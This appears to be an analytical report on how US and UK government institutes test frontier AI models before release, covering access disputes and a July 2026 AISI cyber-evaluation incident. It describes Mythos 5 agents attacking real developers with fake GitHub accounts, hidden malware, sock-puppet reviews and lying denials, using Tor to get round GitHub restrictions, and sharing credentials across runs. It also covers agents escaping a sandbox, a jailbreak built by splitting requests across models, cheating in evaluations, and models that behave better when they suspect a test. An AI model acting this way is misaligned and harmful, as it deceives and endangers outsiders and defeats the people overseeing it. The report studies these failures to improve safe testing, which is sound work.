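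The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as other research. They also support testing in classified environments, which would let evaluators use information about weapons or attack methods that they could not share with a company's ordinary staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in such environments, but NIST did not say that every model would go through classified testing.

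By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. NIST doesn't name any of them. The total appears to include assessments of models already on the market, and CAISI may have evaluated the same model more than once, so it may have tested fewer than 40 models before release. Only four of the table's entries mention CAISI or its predecessor. System cards may describe other evaluations, and CAISI publishes some findings itself, including an assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek, but outsiders probably have no detailed account of most of the 40.

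NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is good evidence that CAISI tests capability on less protected versions. The statement does not establish which safeguards were missing or whether all five companies supply such versions. "Frequently" also implies that developers sometimes supply models with their usual safeguards, and in those cases refusals or classifiers could have lowered the scores.

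NIST also does not say whether CAISI routinely tests full production systems. CAISI tested one in 2025, when it attacked the released version of ChatGPT agent, but one example does not show that it tests every company's safeguards.

In June 2026, Gizmodo reported that CAISI would probably continue to evaluate models internally but might not be able to publish the findings. In August, the White House decided not to publish a separate framework for vetting frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the process to volunteer. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the framework calls for a helpful-only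 model, a full production system or both.

### UK AISI and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that similar US organisations had received it. ITPro's account of that report did not name them, so it is unclear whether CAISI was included. ITPro also described the release as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

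Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The statement does not explain why a government tester could not be an exception. Ticong notes that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet AISI tested it. The comparison is imperfect, because the publicly known AISI test took place in July, after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Still, it shows that limiting a model's customers to the United States had not always kept it from AISI.

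In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which stopped foreigners from using them. According to ITPro, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to get the controls lifted. Anthropic may have been reluctant to risk another ban by giving a foreign agency a less restricted model, but this is a guess about its motives.

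Ruberry (2026) described the dispute in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* as Anthropic declining to submit its "latest model". That is slightly too broad, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, for general use. AISI could presumably have attacked its safeguards after the release, as other outside testers could.

But the public version would have been almost useless for measuring the model's cyber capability. Like Fable 5, it passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, and its classifiers trigger so consistently on cyber tests that its scores are nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Without access to Mythos 5.1 or a similar configuration, AISI could not measure the new model's cyber capability. It also missed the period before launch, when its findings could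 most easily have led to changes in the safeguards.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested Astra before release and could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Parliament had also struggled to get information from AISI. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting.

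### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

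A senior US official justified the request by saying that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The British government replied that the risks crossed national borders and that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The companies' actions are less clear. Mint wrote that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", citing Mythos 5.1. This is an inference, since Anthropic's quoted explanation does not mention a White House request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and press accounts differed on whether it would or only might withhold its models.

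All three models had already launched when the request became public. If AISI could use the released versions like any other customer, the request mattered mainly for configurations that customers could not get, such as helpful-only models and versions with classifiers off. With the released versions, AISI could have tested the public safeguards, but not the limits of the models' abilities.

The Telegraph reported that by 11 October the US government had changed its position and American developers could again give AISI early access. According to Reuters' account of that report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

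Later events support the Telegraph's account. Help Net Security reported on 10 November that AISI had tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, so AISI had recovered early access to at least one new Anthropic model. By December, AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was still providing access that ordinary customers do not have. These reports do not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

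AISI's access still depends on voluntary agreements, and the US government has shown it is willing to interfere with them. Narayan said he was confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The US review of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. If the official was right about "every new frontier model", US authorities reviewed Astra too, presumably before AISI tested it. The official did not say which version they received or what they examined.

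Press accounts differ on the purpose of these US reviews. Mint reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, while Business Standard reported that the White House wanted to make sure the models themselves were secure.

To protect US systems, reviewers would want the least restricted version of the model available, but to decide whether the model itself is secure, they would have to attack its safeguards and examine how the developer protects its weights.

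A review that leads to no changes in a model's safeguards is therefore reassuring only if the reviewers tried to break them.

OpenAI says it tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and strengthened them again when it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level. The resulting measures include encrypted checkpoints, stricter access controls and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. OpenAI's reasons for these measures do not show what government reviewers tested.

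### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can often check a claim that a model is highly capable without knowing which protections were active. For example, AISI's finding that Astra could take over a simulated company network supports OpenAI's view that the model is exceptionally capable in cybersecurity. The finding does not directly prove that Astra meets the Critical threshold, which concerns real, hardened systems.

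Claims that a model is below a threshold are harder to check. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. To judge that conclusion, an outsider needs to know whether the tested version could refuse requests.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 partly answers such questions because each section states which configuration the company tested. But Anthropic uses the model's name inconsistently, describing Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 and in another as having "no safeguards". It ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Since Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share weights, this was apparently the production model with its classifiers off, not a helpful-only model, so refusals could still have lowered some scores.

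Anthropic also says that external evaluators may receive versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". This is clearer than NIST's phrase about reduced or removed safeguards because it distinguishes the model's training from the protections around the model. Still, readers would need to know which evaluator tested which version, and which result came from each test, before using the results to judge a claim about the model.

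Comparisons between system cards can be misleading even when the model names match. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in September 2026, once to correct health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. The card's change log makes these revisions easier to follow. OpenAI also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally tested, so two documents that refer to "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not describe exactly the same model.

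Private testers sometimes give the public more detailed evidence about safeguards than governments do. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and having a less capable model supply the critical steps.

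Anthropic does not consider these results a serious failure, partly because it expects less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Readers can question that judgement because Anthropic describes the method and the amount of work involved. Repeating the tasks with only the weaker model would show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

Outsiders have less evidence for assessing the safeguards of Fable 5.2. In early testing, the model blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true if most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. AISI tested the underlying model before release, but Help Net Security does not report whether AISI attacked the classifiers, so its testing can't be taken as independent support for Anthropic's claim.

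AISI's finding about Mythos 5 has stronger corroboration, because Anthropic examined the same behaviour and both organisations published their results. Anthropic replayed the July run from a point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the real project in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs under similar conditions. This evidence does not concern the cyber safeguards, which AISI had disabled.

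## Security risks of testing models without safeguards

In the July run that Anthropic replayed, Mythos 5 had reached real people because AISI was testing it with the cyber classifiers off and internet access available. Testers take on some risk of this kind whenever they remove a model's protections, which gives developers a reason to limit what they give testers.

### What testers have to replace

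When a customer's agent tries to do something harmful, a classifier can block the attack, a monitor can pause the conversation and the developer can suspend the account. Testers who work without these safeguards have to stop the harm after the model has chosen an action but before it affects anyone else. They usually rely on a sandbox to keep the agent away from both their own systems and outsiders, but a sandbox can protect the testers' systems and still let the agent reach outsiders.

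Containment of this kind matters mainly for agents with tools. A helpful-only model that answers virology questions in text cannot attack anyone, but its answers, or a way to get more of them, could reach the wrong person. Developers often exempt testers from blocks and bans, so someone who stole a tester's credentials could make harmful requests that would quickly get an ordinary customer banned. Transcripts are also sensitive because they may contain a working exploit or jailbreak prompt.

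There is little public evidence of such leaks. In *Unauthorized Group Claimed to Have Gained Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos*, spbavarva relays a TechCrunch report about outsiders using Anthropic's restricted cyber model. Anthropic was investigating and said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised its internal systems. The report doesn't involve a government tester, but an institute's account would be at least as attractive to a thief.

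Information can also leak to the agent. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent with internet access could pass such details on.

### The July 2026 incident

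AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's infrastructure. AISI left the agents' internet access open so that they could download the tools a human attacker would have.

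Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so they were not all separate incidents.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that that agent followed coincidental matches in keywords and network records and mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the exercise. It created fake GitHub accounts and submitted malware hidden in an apparently ordinary bug fix, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. It also emailed the developers to press for approval, and used a file-transfer service to try to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious files. When another GitHub user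 identified the code as malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage. AISI found no real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had a limited effect outside the test. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding, and only narrowly.

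In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub credentials so that agents in other runs could use them, and some did. GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six internet services, got past four CAPTCHAs (checks meant to keep out automated users) and put a malicious server online. The machine it was targeting was part of the exercise, but the internet services it used were not.

AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

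Anthropic said the test conditions did not match the configuration of any model in commercial use, according to *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*, a report on the Ukrainian technology site Компьютерное Обозрение. OpenAI told CNBC that the incidents took place in partner safety evaluations with reduced protections, unlike normal use. AISI agrees, but says that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice in frontier evaluations.

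The developers' reply is accurate and relevant to anyone worried about the public products. It is less reassuring about use by a company's own staff or its most trusted customers, who may use models with fewer protections. It also does not show that the usual classifiers would have stopped the attack, much of which consisted of opening accounts and writing persuasive messages. A classifier built to recognise exploits could miss those steps.

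### How much was the set-up and how much the model

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of network restrictions more surprising than the agents' behaviour. He considered attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" when agents had open internet access and no classifiers.

AISI's explanation supports part of this criticism. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

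The set-up also doesn't explain the differences between models. Unsanctioned action occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models had no such runs, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, a model as prone to unsanctioned action as Mythos 5 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of showing none. These figures are rough because agents could find and reuse what earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent.

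Järviniemi and colleagues separated the two influences more carefully. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. It continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

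A clear prohibition therefore made a large difference, and AISI could have included one. But Mythos 5 should not have needed one when it had evidence that the target was real. The remaining 12% may overstate how often the model would ignore a normal instruction, because testers usually put limits in the system prompt or the user's request, not in a summary.

The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated challenges with the cyber classifiers off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down for not trying.

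| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
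| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met or expected an obstacle. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past the obstacle, so testers can't assume that a sandbox adequate for one generation of models will be adequate for the next.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. Their view is the safer one for designing test environments,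 because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still attack someone in a more convincing test environment.

The set-up gave the agents the opportunity, and Mythos 5 was far more inclined than most models to take it. Better alignment would reduce the risk, but testers often receive a model because nobody yet knows how it behaves. AISI (2026) now says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

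### AISI's response

AISI had seen warning signs before the alert. On 21 July, a week earlier, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and concedes that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its evaluation work. During the pause, which lasted about two months, AISI ran its simulated supply-chain tests of Astra, so it could still study some dangerous behaviour.

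One change was tighter control of internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. This is probably the most valuable change, because an agent without a connection cannot reach the internet, whatever its reason for trying.

AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test is running. This could have shortened the July incident by days, but it is less reliable if it depends on the model's own reasoning. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checks where traffic is going does not have this problem.

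Finally, AISI changed how it designs evaluations. Designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended route to a solution works. That last check would have caught the prompt error.

By late October, some of the work was still unfinished:

- AISI had resumed most of its evaluation activity, but not all of it, and described the completed changes as a first phase.
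- METR had yet to complete an independent review. AISI was giving it the transcripts and the access it needed.
- AISI was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. iTnews reported in August that it had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts.
- The causes of Mythos 5's behaviour remained uncertain, partly because AISI's researchers lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported on 12 October that AISI and the NCSC would help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Ministers also intend to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

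### Developers' reasons for limiting access

The most obvious risk is misuse. A helpful-only model gives dangerous help to anyone who can send it a prompt, so each additional tester adds people and computers that the developer has to trust. This is a strong reason to vet testers and keep their number small, but a weaker reason to exclude a government institute, because developers and their private partners run the same kind of test. Excluding an institute would not have prevented the four incidents that Anthropic found in cyber evaluations built by one outside partner, all of which occurred with the usual cyber safeguards off. The partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told it was not.

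Leaks of information about classifiers are a separate concern. Testers learn which inputs get past the classifiers and sometimes see their scores or the policy behind them. Testers also build their own attacks, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on classifiers that AISI helped introduce. A stolen universal jailbreak could work against the public product until the developer fixes it, whereas a stolen exploit helps with one target. Outside testing is still useful because developers can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and skilled outsiders often find ones that staff have missed. Disclosing these weaknesses to the developer promptly and privately keeps that benefit while reducing the danger.

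Access also takes staff time, both for regular collaboration like OpenAI's with AISI in 2025 and for the months of work that follow an incident like July's. A large developer can spare the staff for its most capable models. A standard package of access would be more realistic for smaller developers or minor updates.

None of these was Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

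### What safer access costs

The least disruptive protection is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let testers send requests to them. Nobody can steal the weights from the institute, and the developer can cut off a compromised account. Results need not become less realistic, but testers lose some independence. The developer may be able to read their questions and could use them to prepare the next model, and testers have to trust that they are using the version they were promised. Server access also does not contain an agent, because the agent acts through the tester's machines wherever the weights are.

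Time-limited accounts shorten the period in which stolen credentials are useful, but they also limit what testers can find. Apollo's three days with Astra were too few to support a firm conclusion, and a determined attacker faces no such deadline. AISI's investigation depended on running Mythos 5 again after the incident. If AISI's access had expired when the original test ended, it would have had to ask Anthropic for more. A developer could avoid this by agreeing in advance to restore access for follow-up work.

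Audit trails make it possible to find harm, though they don't directly prevent it. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, in what configuration and who approved it, like the records companies keep of changes to their software. Anthropic needed such records to search more than 141,000 past runs for cases where models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it could contact had not noticed anything, so testers can't rely on victims to report incidents.

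The developer needs the records to learn from them and check the institute's claims, but full access would reveal the institute's methods. For the July transcripts, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full text and a larger group could read a redacted version. This is a sensible compromise, though the public must still rely on a small number of people.

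CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified facilities, which offer stronger control over staff, equipment and transcripts. But if the model runs inside the facility, the government has to protect the model's weights as well as the test. An agent there would presumably have little or no internet access, so its tools would be less realistic. CAISI would be more independent of the developer, which might not see the test questions, but outsiders would have almost no way to check the result. The developer might also receive too little detail to fix any weakness the test found.

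Full simulation best protects people outside the test, because nothing the agent does has effects beyond the simulation. However, models differ in how often they detect that they are in one. In 89% of Astra's runs in the 100-scenario evaluation, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. AISI's researchers therefore left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident. Detection can undermine the whole result of a propensity test, but it may matter less for a capability test, provided the model still tries its best.

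Testers can compromise by letting an agent download approved software from a local copy of the internet's package libraries while blocking everything else. This would have served AISI's original purpose in opening the connection in July, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker can look up anything. It also leaves one component connected to both the sandbox and the outside world. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw in such a component, a package-registry proxy, on their way to Hugging Face.
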